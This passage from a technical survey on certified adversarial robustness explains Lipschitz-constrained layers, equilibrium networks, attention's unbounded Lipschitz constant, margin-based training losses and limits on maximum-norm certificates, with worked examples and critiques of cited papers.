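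The step size depends on the spectral norm, and underestimating the norm makes the step too long. Meunier and colleagues ran one iteration of the usual norm estimate per training step and 100 before certifying. They trained networks of up to 1,000 layers without normalisation, but the extra depth did not improve accuracy. Their largest network in the main comparison reached 78.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a CRA of 64.4% at ε = 36/255.

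A CPL can shrink distances, so its certificates may be smaller than necessary. At ε = 36/255, the smallest CPL network and a ten-layer SOC network had almost the same CRA (62.3% and 62.0%), but under a ten-step attack of size 0.8, the CPL network was over ten percentage points more accurate. Meunier and colleagues suggest that their layers are more robust than the certificates show. A stronger attack might narrow the difference.

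They also state, incorrectly, that some 1-Lipschitz linear maps cannot be built from any number of such gradient steps. A linear gradient step can be any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, including every reflection and every diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The singular value decomposition writes any 1-Lipschitz matrix as a product of two orthogonal matrices with such a diagonal matrix between them, and every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections. Enough steps can therefore produce any 1-Lipschitz linear map.

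### Bounding weights and activations together

The proof for the CPL relies on each activation changing in the same direction as its input, and by no more than the input does. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses the same property in LipSDP, a general method for computing a Lipschitz bound for a network whose weights are already set.

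For a network W₁σ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ with one hidden layer, let d and s again be the differences between inputs and activations. Each unit satisfies sᵢ((W₀d)ᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0. Weighting these inequalities by non-negative numbers, the entries of a diagonal matrix T, and adding them gives sᵀT(W₀d − s) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ for which some T makes the block matrix with rows

(−ρI, W₀ᵀT) and (TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁)

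negative semidefinite, which means that multiplying it from both sides by the same vector never gives a positive number. For the vector (d, s), this condition reads

‖W₁s‖² + 2sᵀT(W₀d − s) ≤ ρ‖d‖².

The second term is never negative, so the output changes by at most √ρ·‖d‖, and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem whose global optimum solvers can find. For deeper networks, a larger matrix combines the inequalities of all hidden units.

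For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product rule gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, while LipSDP gives the exact constant 1 with T = I. When x rises, the first unit cannot fall and the second cannot rise, so their changes cannot have the same sign. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, LipSDP still gives 2 because its inequalities do not encode that only one of the units is active at a time.

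Fazlyab and colleagues found that their bounds for digit classifiers nearly equaled the true constants. They also proposed a version in which T has entries that couple pairs of units, on the grounds that all units use the same activation function, but that version is unsound. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10) has slope 1 between 0 and 10, but if T has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), their condition holds for every positive ρ, which would imply a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) and later work use a diagonal T.

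Even with a diagonal T, the method takes much more computation than multiplying norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports severe difficulties with the deep and wide networks used in practice, despite several attempts to split the problem into smaller ones.

### Layers that satisfy the condition by construction

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid the solver by choosing T with a formula. Their layer computes

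x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

and is 1-Lipschitz if T is diagonal and T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The proof follows the one for the CPL, with a separate step size for each unit. The weighted inequality is now sᵀT⁻¹s ≤ sᵀT⁻¹Wd, and the condition on T ensures that ‖WᵀT⁻¹s‖² is at most sᵀT⁻¹s. The squared distance between the outputs is therefore at most ‖d‖² − 4sᵀT⁻¹s + 4sᵀT⁻¹s = ‖d‖².

Choosing T = ‖W‖₂²·I gives the CPL. Taking the sums of absolute values in the rows of WWᵀ, as AOL does, gives a residual version of AOL. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) adds a trainable positive number qᵢ for each unit and sets

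Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ.

Suppose WWᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). With equal q, the entries of T are 2 and 3, so the step sizes 2/Tᵢᵢ are 1 and 0.67. The CPL uses 2/2.62 = 0.76 for both units, and the SLL gives the same step sizes when q₂/q₁ is 1.62. Training can therefore adjust each unit's step size by changing q, and the SLL doesn't require a spectral norm estimate.

According to *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), the SLL's extra computation is small enough to make it more efficient than earlier Lipschitz architectures. The skip connection requires the layer's input and output to have the same width, so networks pad smaller inputs with zeros.

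The condition on T covers only activations that act on each unit separately, so it excludes MaxMin and GroupSort. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives inequalities for these activations, but uses them to compute bounds, not in the SLL formula. In October 2023, Araujo and colleagues added an erratum saying that the accuracies in their original conference paper were wrong because of an implementation error.

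The Sandwich layer, from Wang and Manchester's *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), has no skip connection. It places the activation between two matrices:

√2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a trainable diagonal matrix with positive entries, and a Cayley transform for rectangular matrices produces A and B from free parameters. To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, let u = Ψs. Weighting the activation inequalities by the squares of Ψ's entries gives ‖u‖² ≤ √2·uᵀBd. The squared distance between the outputs is

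2‖Aᵀu‖² = 2‖u‖² − 2‖Bᵀu‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2·Bᵀu‖²,

which is at most ‖d‖².

The joint constraint allows more networks than separate constraints on A and B. The matrices √2·A and √2·B can each stretch some vectors by a factor of 1.41, so with Ψ = I the product rule may give a constant as high as 2. The table in Brau and colleagues' tutorial omits both factors of √2. A ReLU layer built from that formula would have a constant of at most ½. Certificates computed with a bound of 1 per layer would still be valid, but after ten layers they would be about a thousand times too small.

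### Linear residual blocks

*Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LiResNet, which moves the activation outside the skip connection. The residual part x + Wx is then a single linear map, (I + W)x, so one can estimate its spectral norm directly instead of using the bound 1 + ‖W‖₂.

For example, if W has rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0), the general bound is 1.1 but the spectral norm of I + W is 1.005. Over twelve blocks, the bounds grow to 3.1 and 1.06. In LiResNet, W is a convolution. LiResNet includes the computed bound in the training loss, as Leino and colleagues did, rather than forcing the norm to be 1. The skip connection makes deep networks easier to train, and the activations between blocks provide the nonlinearity.

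### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network has no fixed number of layers. Its hidden vector z is the solution of

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

and its output is Vz plus a bias. The equation describes an infinitely deep network that uses the same weights in every layer and receives the input x each time. An ordinary deep network is a special case, in which z contains all the hidden layers and W connects each layer only to the next.

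Such an equation may have no solution or several. With one ReLU unit, z = ReLU(z + 1) has no solution, while z = ReLU(2z − 1) has two, 0 and 1. The equation z = ReLU(wz + x) has exactly one solution for every x if w is less than 1. This includes large negative w, although repeatedly applying the right-hand side may then fail to converge.

Winston and Kolter's *Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2020) extends this condition to matrices. It requires every eigenvalue of the symmetric part, ½(W + Wᵀ), to be at most 1 − m for some positive m. The parameterisation

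W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

satisfies this for any A and B, because B − Bᵀ does not affect the symmetric part and −AᵀA can only lower its eigenvalues. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the network then has a unique solution and its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖U‖₂‖V‖₂/m.

Revay, Wang and Manchester sharpened the bound in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020). The output is γ-Lipschitz if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

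2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)VᵀV − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ

positive definite. The first three terms alone guarantee a unique solution. The proof again starts from the activation inequalities. If d is the difference between two inputs and s the difference between the solutions, the inequalities give

sᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)s ≤ 2sᵀΛUd ≤ (1/γ)‖UᵀΛs‖² + γ‖d‖².

The matrix condition implies that the left side is at least (1/γ)‖Vs‖² + (1/γ)‖UᵀΛs‖². Cancelling the shared term leaves ‖Vs‖ ≤ γ‖d‖. When W = 0, the matrix condition matches LipSDP's for one hidden layer, except in the boundary case.

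Revay and colleagues constructed the weights from free parameters so that a chosen Lipschitz bound γ holds throughout training. They reported that the bounds were very accurate for image classifiers and that limiting γ improved robustness to attacks. Havens and colleagues later showed that CPL, SLL, AOL and Sandwich layers are special cases of these networks with the same Lipschitz bounds.

Recurrent equilibrium networks, also by Revay, Wang and Manchester, add a memory that passes from one time step to the next. Similar matrix conditions ensure that two copies of the network with different initial memories converge if they receive the same inputs. These conditions can also bound how much a change to the input sequence affects the output sequence.

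### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of a text, and represents each token i as a vector xᵢ. Attention multiplies all the vectors by a matrix and replaces each xᵢ with a weighted average of the results. To find the weights for token i, it multiplies xᵢ and each xⱼ by trainable matrices, takes the inner product of the two resulting vectors, and applies softmax to the scaled inner products over all j.

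Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. An example with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, a and −a, and all weight matrices equal to 1 shows why. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so its output is the average of the three, which is 0. Moving this token slightly upwards raises its score with a and lowers its score with −a. Its output then rises at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3, which is 67 for a = 10 and grows without limit as a increases. With a = 10, moving the token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8.

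The problem arises because the size of the other tokens affects the output twice, once through the scores and once through the values that attention averages. Softmax is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is ½.

Attention is Lipschitz when the tokens are bounded in size, as they are when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but the known bounds on its Lipschitz constant are large. Luo and colleagues list one that grows with the square of the number of tokens and another that grows with the square root of that number. For a single layer with 64 tokens, weight matrices of norm 1 and inputs of norm up to 10, the first bound is about 830,000 and the second about 2,800.

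### Repairing or replacing attention

Kim and colleagues replaced the inner product with the negative squared distance between the two transformed tokens. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, the distant tokens receive almost no weight, so they have little effect on the output. This works only if the same matrix transforms both tokens, because each token then has distance zero from itself and always keeps a substantial weight. With two different matrices, as in Brau and colleagues' formula, a token can be far from itself after the transformations and equally close to two others that lie far apart, and its output can again change arbitrarily fast. Even with a shared matrix, the Lipschitz bound grows with the number of tokens.

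LipsFormer (2023) changes every component of a vision transformer. It computes attention scores from the angles between tokens instead of their inner products. It replaces layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation and so becomes very steep when all values are nearly equal, with CenterNorm. CenterNorm essentially only subtracts the mean, a projection with Lipschitz constant 1. A small weight on each residual branch limits the growth of the Lipschitz bound. With 1-Lipschitz branches and a weight of 0.1, 24 blocks have a bound of about 10, compared with about 17 million without the weight. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, note that the LipsFormer paper reports neither a Lipschitz estimate nor robust accuracy.

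Menon and colleagues replaced attention in their network, LipShiFT, which keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels, as LipNeXt does. It also uses CenterNorm, MaxMin, linear residual convolutions and a normalised last layer. The table gives their figures for LipShiFT, CertViT (a transformer with distance-based attention) and LiResNet. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then CRA at ε = 36/255, in per cent. Tiny ImageNet photographs are 64 × 64 pixels.

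| Network | Mixing of positions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | distance-based attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | shifts | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LipShiFT, with generated training images | shifts | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | – |
| LiResNet, with generated training images | convolutions | 82.1 / 70.0 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 |

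CertViT, the only one of these networks with attention, has similar clean accuracy to LipShiFT, but its certified accuracy is less than half its clean accuracy. LipShiFT's certificates may be too large because Menon and colleagues multiply its Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate. Dropout sets a random share of units to zero during training, but the standard dropout layer in PyTorch, the software they used, leaves all units unchanged after training, so it does not justify lowering the bound. If LipShiFT uses that layer, its certificates are unsound.

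In their tests, higher dropout rates gave higher certified accuracy, which they attribute to this correction. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, LipShiFT trained without generated images kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above its CRA. This result is consistent with the certificates but does not prove them sound.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions these transformers can represent, and cites an earlier proposal for 1-Lipschitz self-attention. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines 1-Lipschitz convolutions with a randomised attention module whose Lipschitz constant is at most 2. If every block contains such a module, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant doubles with each block.

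*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) obtains guarantees by adding noise inside the network, so it does not need a Lipschitz bound for the layers after the noise. The noise behaves as the theory predicts when it is added after the first linear layer, which converts patches into tokens. If it is added after an attention block, the network learns to compensate for it during training and accuracy stays the same at every noise level, but there is no robustness guarantee.

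Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. Hu and colleagues adopted other design ideas from transformers in LipNeXt but avoided attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### Certificates against character edits

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of small changes to text. Inserting one letter near the beginning shifts every later letter, so the old and new texts differ at almost every position. The Levenshtein distance instead counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another.

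A convolutional text classifier can have a Lipschitz bound in this distance. Suppose it slides a window of k characters along the text, computes a number between −1 and 1 for each window, and adds up the results. Replacing a character changes at most k windows. Inserting one removes at most k − 1 windows and creates at most k. The other windows only move, which doesn't affect the sum. One edit therefore changes the sum by at most 2k, however long the text is.

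Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher extended this kind of bound to networks with several convolutional layers in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). They measured differences between hidden-layer outputs with an edit distance for sequences of vectors and used the resulting bounds to train 1-Lipschitz classifiers. Dividing the margin by the bound and rounding down gives a number of edits that cannot change the prediction. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, their certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Their method computed certificates about 10,000 times faster than existing verification methods.

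## Training a constrained network to have large margins

The layers described so far limit how fast a network's scores can change. The certified radius also depends on the margin, which training has to enlarge. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins may give certified radii that are correct but close to zero.

### Cross-entropy and temperature

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. With a single rival class and a margin M, this loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), which keeps falling as M grows. An unconstrained network can lower it by scaling up all its scores. In an experiment by Béthune and colleagues on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

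The scores of a 1-Lipschitz network cannot be scaled up arbitrarily, so the scale of the loss matters. Dividing the scores by a temperature t before the softmax sets this scale and changes the loss to log(1 + e^(−M/t)), where M is the margin. Once M is several times t, the loss is almost zero and training does little to increase M further. At t = 0.01, a margin of 0.05 already gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%, but certifies a radius of only 0.035.

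If F is 1-Lipschitz, F/t has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/t, so training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature t is equivalent to training a network with a permitted constant of 1/t at temperature 1. Changing the training temperature affects the predictions and the radii, unlike rescaling the scores after training. The table shows results, in per cent, from Béthune and colleagues for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They used no data augmentation, which partly explains the low accuracies.

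| Temperature t | Equivalent constant 1/t | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |

The best temperature rises with the radius of interest, from 1/2 for 36/255 to 1 for 72/255 and 2 for 108/255. The warning about tiny certificates applies mainly to low temperatures, where clean accuracy is highest. At t = 1/8, only about one in thirty correct predictions has a certified radius of 108/255. At the default t = 1, the radii are respectable, but accuracy is a problem. Another small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy with a well-chosen temperature or margin setting and basic data augmentation.

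### Losses that ask for a margin

Certifying a radius ε requires a margin M of at least m = √2·L·ε. For L = 1, m is 0.20 at ε = 36/255 and 0.60 at ε = 108/255. The hinge loss, max(0, m − M), penalizes only margins below m. Its gradient with respect to M has constant size until M reaches m and is zero afterwards.

The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss adds a reward for every increase in the margin:

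−M + α·max(0, m − M).

The first term comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. With two classes, the largest difference in average score that a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve between them equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the examples of one class must move to match those of the other. Maximising this difference gives the largest average certificate, if certificates of wrong predictions count as negative. But Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be barely better than chance, even when the classes do not overlap. The hinge term restores accuracy, and α sets its weight. Cross-entropy at a very high temperature behaves like the transport term alone, because every example then contributes about equally to the gradient.

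Béthune and colleagues trained the same architecture with HKR and with cross-entropy on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images. The cross-entropy network, trained at t = 1/256, fitted 99.9% of the training labels but certified only 38% of the training images at 36/255. The HKR network fitted 99.8% of the labels and certified 91% of the images because its margins were much larger.

The loss that Tsuzuku and colleagues used adds the offset m to every wrong class's score before computing cross-entropy. This has the same effect as subtracting m from the correct score. Brau and colleagues give a later version with a temperature, due to Prach and Lampert, which for one rival is

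t·log(1 + e^(−(M − m)/t)).

As t shrinks, this loss approaches the hinge, and the factor t in front keeps its gradient from growing. In the original method, L depended on the weights, so minimizing the loss also pushed L down. In a comparison by Lai and colleagues, an AOL network from Prach and Lampert had the highest CRA on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. Its layers also differ from the other networks' layers, so the loss may not fully explain its high CRA.

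GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, includes the additional output used for certification in training. Cross-entropy treats this output as one more wrong class, so the correct class has to outscore its strongest rival by the margin needed for certification. With one rival, the loss is log(1 + e^(−M) + e^(m − M)), where m is now the pairwise constant times ε. This equals ordinary cross-entropy with an offset of log(1 + e^m). The constant depends on the weights, so training can also reduce the loss by lowering the constant.

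GloRo's additional output depends only on the most threatening rival class. Efficient margin maximisation (EMMA), the loss used for LiResNet, instead raises the scores of all wrong classes before computing cross-entropy. It replaces each wrong class's score F_i with F_i + K_iy·ε_i, where K_iy is the Lipschitz constant for class i and the correct class y. Each ε_i adapts during training, up to a target radius.

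Singla, Singla and Feizi added certificate regularisation to cross-entropy. It subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from the loss, so a correctly classified example earns a reward proportional to its margin. Lai and colleagues proposed logit annealing to replace it in training. Their loss is

−T·(1 − p)^β·log p,

where p is the softmax probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by a temperature T. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5 in most experiments. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks as p grows, which weakens the pull of examples that already have a large margin.

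### Where each loss spends its effort

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network classifies two images correctly, with margins of 0.1 and 1.5. Their certified radii are 0.07 and 1.06, so the first image fails the test at radius 36/255 and the second passes all the usual tests. The table shows how fast each loss falls as the margin grows when there is one rival class. Losses with a target margin use m = 0.6. The other settings are α = 10 for HKR, t = 1/4 for cross-entropy with an offset, and γ = 0.5 for certificate regularisation.

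| Loss | Rate at margin 0.1 | Rate at margin 1.5 | Share of the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, t = 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 28% |
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HKR | 11 | 1 | 8% |
| Cross-entropy with offset | 0.88 | 0.03 | 3% |
| GloRo | 0.72 | 0.39 | 35% |
| Certificate regularisation | 0.98 | 0.68 | 41% |
| Logit annealing | 1.29 | 0.31 | 20% |

With certificate regularisation, cross-entropy contributes 0.48 and 0.18, and the extra term adds 0.5 for each image, so the safe image still accounts for 41% of the total. With logit annealing, the offset and temperature change the margins to (0.1 − 2)/0.75 = −2.53 and (1.5 − 2)/0.75 = −0.67, so p is 0.07 and 0.34. The rates are then 1.29 and 0.31, and the safe image's share is 20%.

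Without the factor (1 − p)⁵, the rates would be 0.93 and 0.66, and the safe image's share would be 42%. In this example, the annealing mainly offsets a side effect of the large ξ. The hinge and the low-temperature offset loss concentrate even more on the vulnerable image.

Lai and colleagues object that the gradient of certificate regularisation jumps when the prediction becomes correct and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The gradient does jump, as does that of the hinge, but it grows without limit only when taken with respect to p. Backpropagation uses the gradient with respect to the scores, which stays constant at γ for this term. The real difference from cross-entropy is that cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the scores shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1.

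### Does limited capacity keep margins small?

Lai and colleagues justify annealing with a claim about capacity. They argue that a Lipschitz network cannot give every training image a large margin, so training should not waste capacity on images that already have one. Their theorem uses the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average ramp loss on n training examples is at least

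P − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here P is the probability of an error on a new input, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of this family of networks can match random signs on the training set. A second result bounds R by L/τ times the average norm of the inputs. Lai and colleagues conclude that a small L keeps R small and therefore keeps the margin loss high.

The theorem rearranges a standard generalisation bound. It implies that a network from a simple family cannot overfit severely, that is, do much better on the training set than on new data. If the network rarely errs on new data, P is small and the theorem allows a training loss of zero, however small R is. Low complexity therefore does not by itself rule out large margins.

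The bound on R is also too loose to be informative. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a norm of about 28. For L = τ = 1, R is then at most about 28, so the lower bound on the training loss is about −55, although the ramp loss is never negative. The bound on R does not shrink as n grows either, so it does not support the further remark that a large training set limits complexity.

The experiment with random labels suggests the opposite. The HKR network certified 91% of its training images at 36/255, so its ramp loss was at most 0.09 with τ set to the margin that this radius requires. Its error on new images was 99%. By the theorem, 2R must then be close to 0.9, so this family of 1-Lipschitz networks was far from simple at that radius. The network certified only 19% of its training images at 72/255, but the hinge term required a margin large enough only for 36/255.

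Geometry limits margins more directly, because the certified radii of two images with different predicted classes cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Lai and colleagues observed that no training margin in their networks exceeded 2.0, even when they increased γ. Both facts support the advice to stop rewarding very large margins, independently of the theorem.

Logit annealing gives modest gains. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised CRA from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Adding logit annealing to LiResNet on ImageNet raised CRA at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. In the larger version of BRONet, a network built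 from BRO layers and introduced in the same paper, it raised CRA on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 70.6% at 36/255 but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the annealing. On CIFAR-100, as β rose from 1 to 7, CRA stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at 36/255 and fell from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255. Lai and colleagues did not test β = 0, which would remove the annealing but keep the offset and temperature. Those two settings may account for most of the improvement.

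### Adjusting the Lipschitz constant during training

Temperature and the permitted Lipschitz constant are interchangeable during training, so one can tune the constant directly. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) does this using calibration as the criterion. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual correction for poor calibration, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's scores by the number T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one.

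Lipschitz scaling training (LiST) sets aside 10% of the training images and computes T on them after every epoch. It then replaces L with L/T and spreads the new constant evenly over the layers. At first the network is underconfident, so L rises. As the network fits the data and becomes overconfident, L falls and settles where T is about 1. The network then trains for another 100 epochs on all the training images with L fixed.

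On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and starting values between 0.01 and 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. The table compares LiST with networks trained at a fixed L, with values in per cent. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. The attack is AutoAttack with a Euclidean perturbation size of 0.5.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack |
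|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 23.0 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 13.5 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 3.2 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 1.6 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 43.3 |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 63.1 | 53.0 |

LiST gives the best calibration, but without an offset its CRA is little more than half that of the network with L = 4. A constant that gives good calibration is therefore not necessarily a good one for certification. With an offset of 3, LiST comes close to the L = 4 network in both clean accuracy and CRA and is much better calibrated. Chiron and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the fixed-L networks, though. It only rescales the scores, so it could improve the calibration of the L = 4 network without lowering its CRA. An unconstrained network with adversarial training had 87.0%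 clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under the same attack, but it provided no certificates.

The certified result without an offset is also uncertain. For what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 setting, Chiron and colleagues report a CRA of 34.5% in one place and 25.8% in another. The standard deviation over three runs was only 1.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chiron and colleagues prove that some Lipschitz constant L gives T = 1 if the trained network's scores vary continuously with L, and if networks are underconfident for small L and overconfident for large L. T must then pass through 1 in between. Continuity may not hold, since a small change can lead training to a different solution, and it is not known whether only one such constant exists. The constant also depends on the data. With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, L settled at 5.2. Chiron and colleagues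 attribute this to a simpler task, but the classes were the same. A more likely reason is that a network overfits a small training set sooner, so it becomes overconfident at a smaller L.

### The radius used in training

The training radius can differ from the test radius. Margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images, and a larger training radius can help make up for this. Lai and colleagues set EMMA's target to 108/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 72/255 on ImageNet, and reported CRA at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 for the same network. The offset of 2 in logit annealing would correspond to a radius of 1.41, ten times 36/255. Hardly any training image reaches such a margin, so the offset's purpose is to keep the gradient from fading too early.

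Training with too large a radius lowers accuracy, because it enlarges the margins of some images while leaving others near the boundary misclassified. When the test radii are far apart, one network may not perform well at every radius. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for ε = 36/255 and ε = 1. With L = 1, the general formula requires a margin of 0.20 for the first and 1.41 for the second. Their results at the two radii therefore come from different classifiers, and a user cannot combine the clean accuracy of one with the certified radii of the other.

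## Certified radii in the maximum norm

Most of the certificates described so far cover Euclidean perturbations, and they guarantee little against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. If each of d input values moves by ε, the perturbation has Euclidean length ε√d. A Euclidean certificate therefore covers all maximum-norm perturbations of size ε only if its radius is at least ε√d.

For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, √d is about 55. Certifying against changes of up to 2 grey levels per value therefore requires a Euclidean radius of 0.43, slightly more than the largest common benchmark of 108/255, and 8 levels (8/255) requires 1.74. The largest training margins that Lai and colleagues saw were about 2.0, for which the general formula gives a radius of only 1.41, so no training image would have a certificate at 8/255.

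Converting in the other direction is just as wasteful. A maximum-norm radius of 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of the smallest Euclidean benchmark. Randomized smoothing doesn't avoid the problem. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that smoothing cannot reach useful certified accuracy at maximum-norm radii much beyond the order of 1/√d.

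### A majority of one

The obvious remedy is to measure every layer in the maximum norm. The absolute values in each row of a weight matrix must then sum to at most 1, and each activation must have slope at most 1. The resulting certificates are valid, but their radii can be very small.

Suppose 101 people vote +1 or −1, and +1 wins by 51 to 50. A linear unit with weights of 1/101 computes the mean and satisfies the constraint. Its output is 1/101, so it certifies a radius of 1/101. This certificate is exact, because lowering every vote by 1/101 brings the mean to zero.

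The median also identifies the majority. If no vote moves by more than r, the median moves by at most r, so it is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm. Its value here is 1, so it certifies a radius of 1. The two classifiers agree on every set of ±1 votes, but their certified radii differ by a factor of 101.

### The theorem on Boolean functions

No other choice of weights, depth or element-wise activation would help. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved this for a whole class of problems. A Boolean function takes d zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1. It is symmetric if the result depends only on the number of ones, as it does for AND, OR, majority and parity. A standard Lipschitz network, in their terminology, consists of linear layers with absolute row sums of at most 1 and element-wise activations with slope at most 1.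 Their theorem is:

For every non-constant symmetric Boolean function of d variables, there is a dataset of zeros and ones, labelled by that function, on which no standard Lipschitz network achieves a certified maximum-norm radius larger than 1/(2d).

"On the dataset" means at every point in it, so a network may exceed the limit at some points. With votes of ±1 instead of 0 and 1, all distances double and the limit becomes 1/d. The mean's radius of 1/101 is therefore the largest radius that any standard network can guarantee for all votes with a majority of one.

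We can illustrate the proof with three votes, each 0 or 1. Three inputs contain one 1, so their majority is 0, and three contain two 1s, so their majority is 1. Six pairs with one input from each group differ in exactly one vote. Each vote differs in two of these pairs, so its changes over all six add up to 2.

A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Its changes over the six pairs therefore also add up to at most 2, and the activation cannot increase them. By the same argument, this bound holds for every unit in later layers and for each of the two class scores. Together the two scores change by at most 4 over the six pairs, so in at least one pair their combined change is at most 2/3.

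In that pair, the lead of one class over the other changes by at most 2/3. The two inputs have different labels, so the lead has to change sign, and one of them has a margin of at most 1/3. Its certified radius is half the margin, so at most 1/6. With d votes, each vote differs in 1/d of the pairs, and the limit is 1/(2d). The proof covers every non-constant symmetric function because each has some number of ones at which adding another changes the label.

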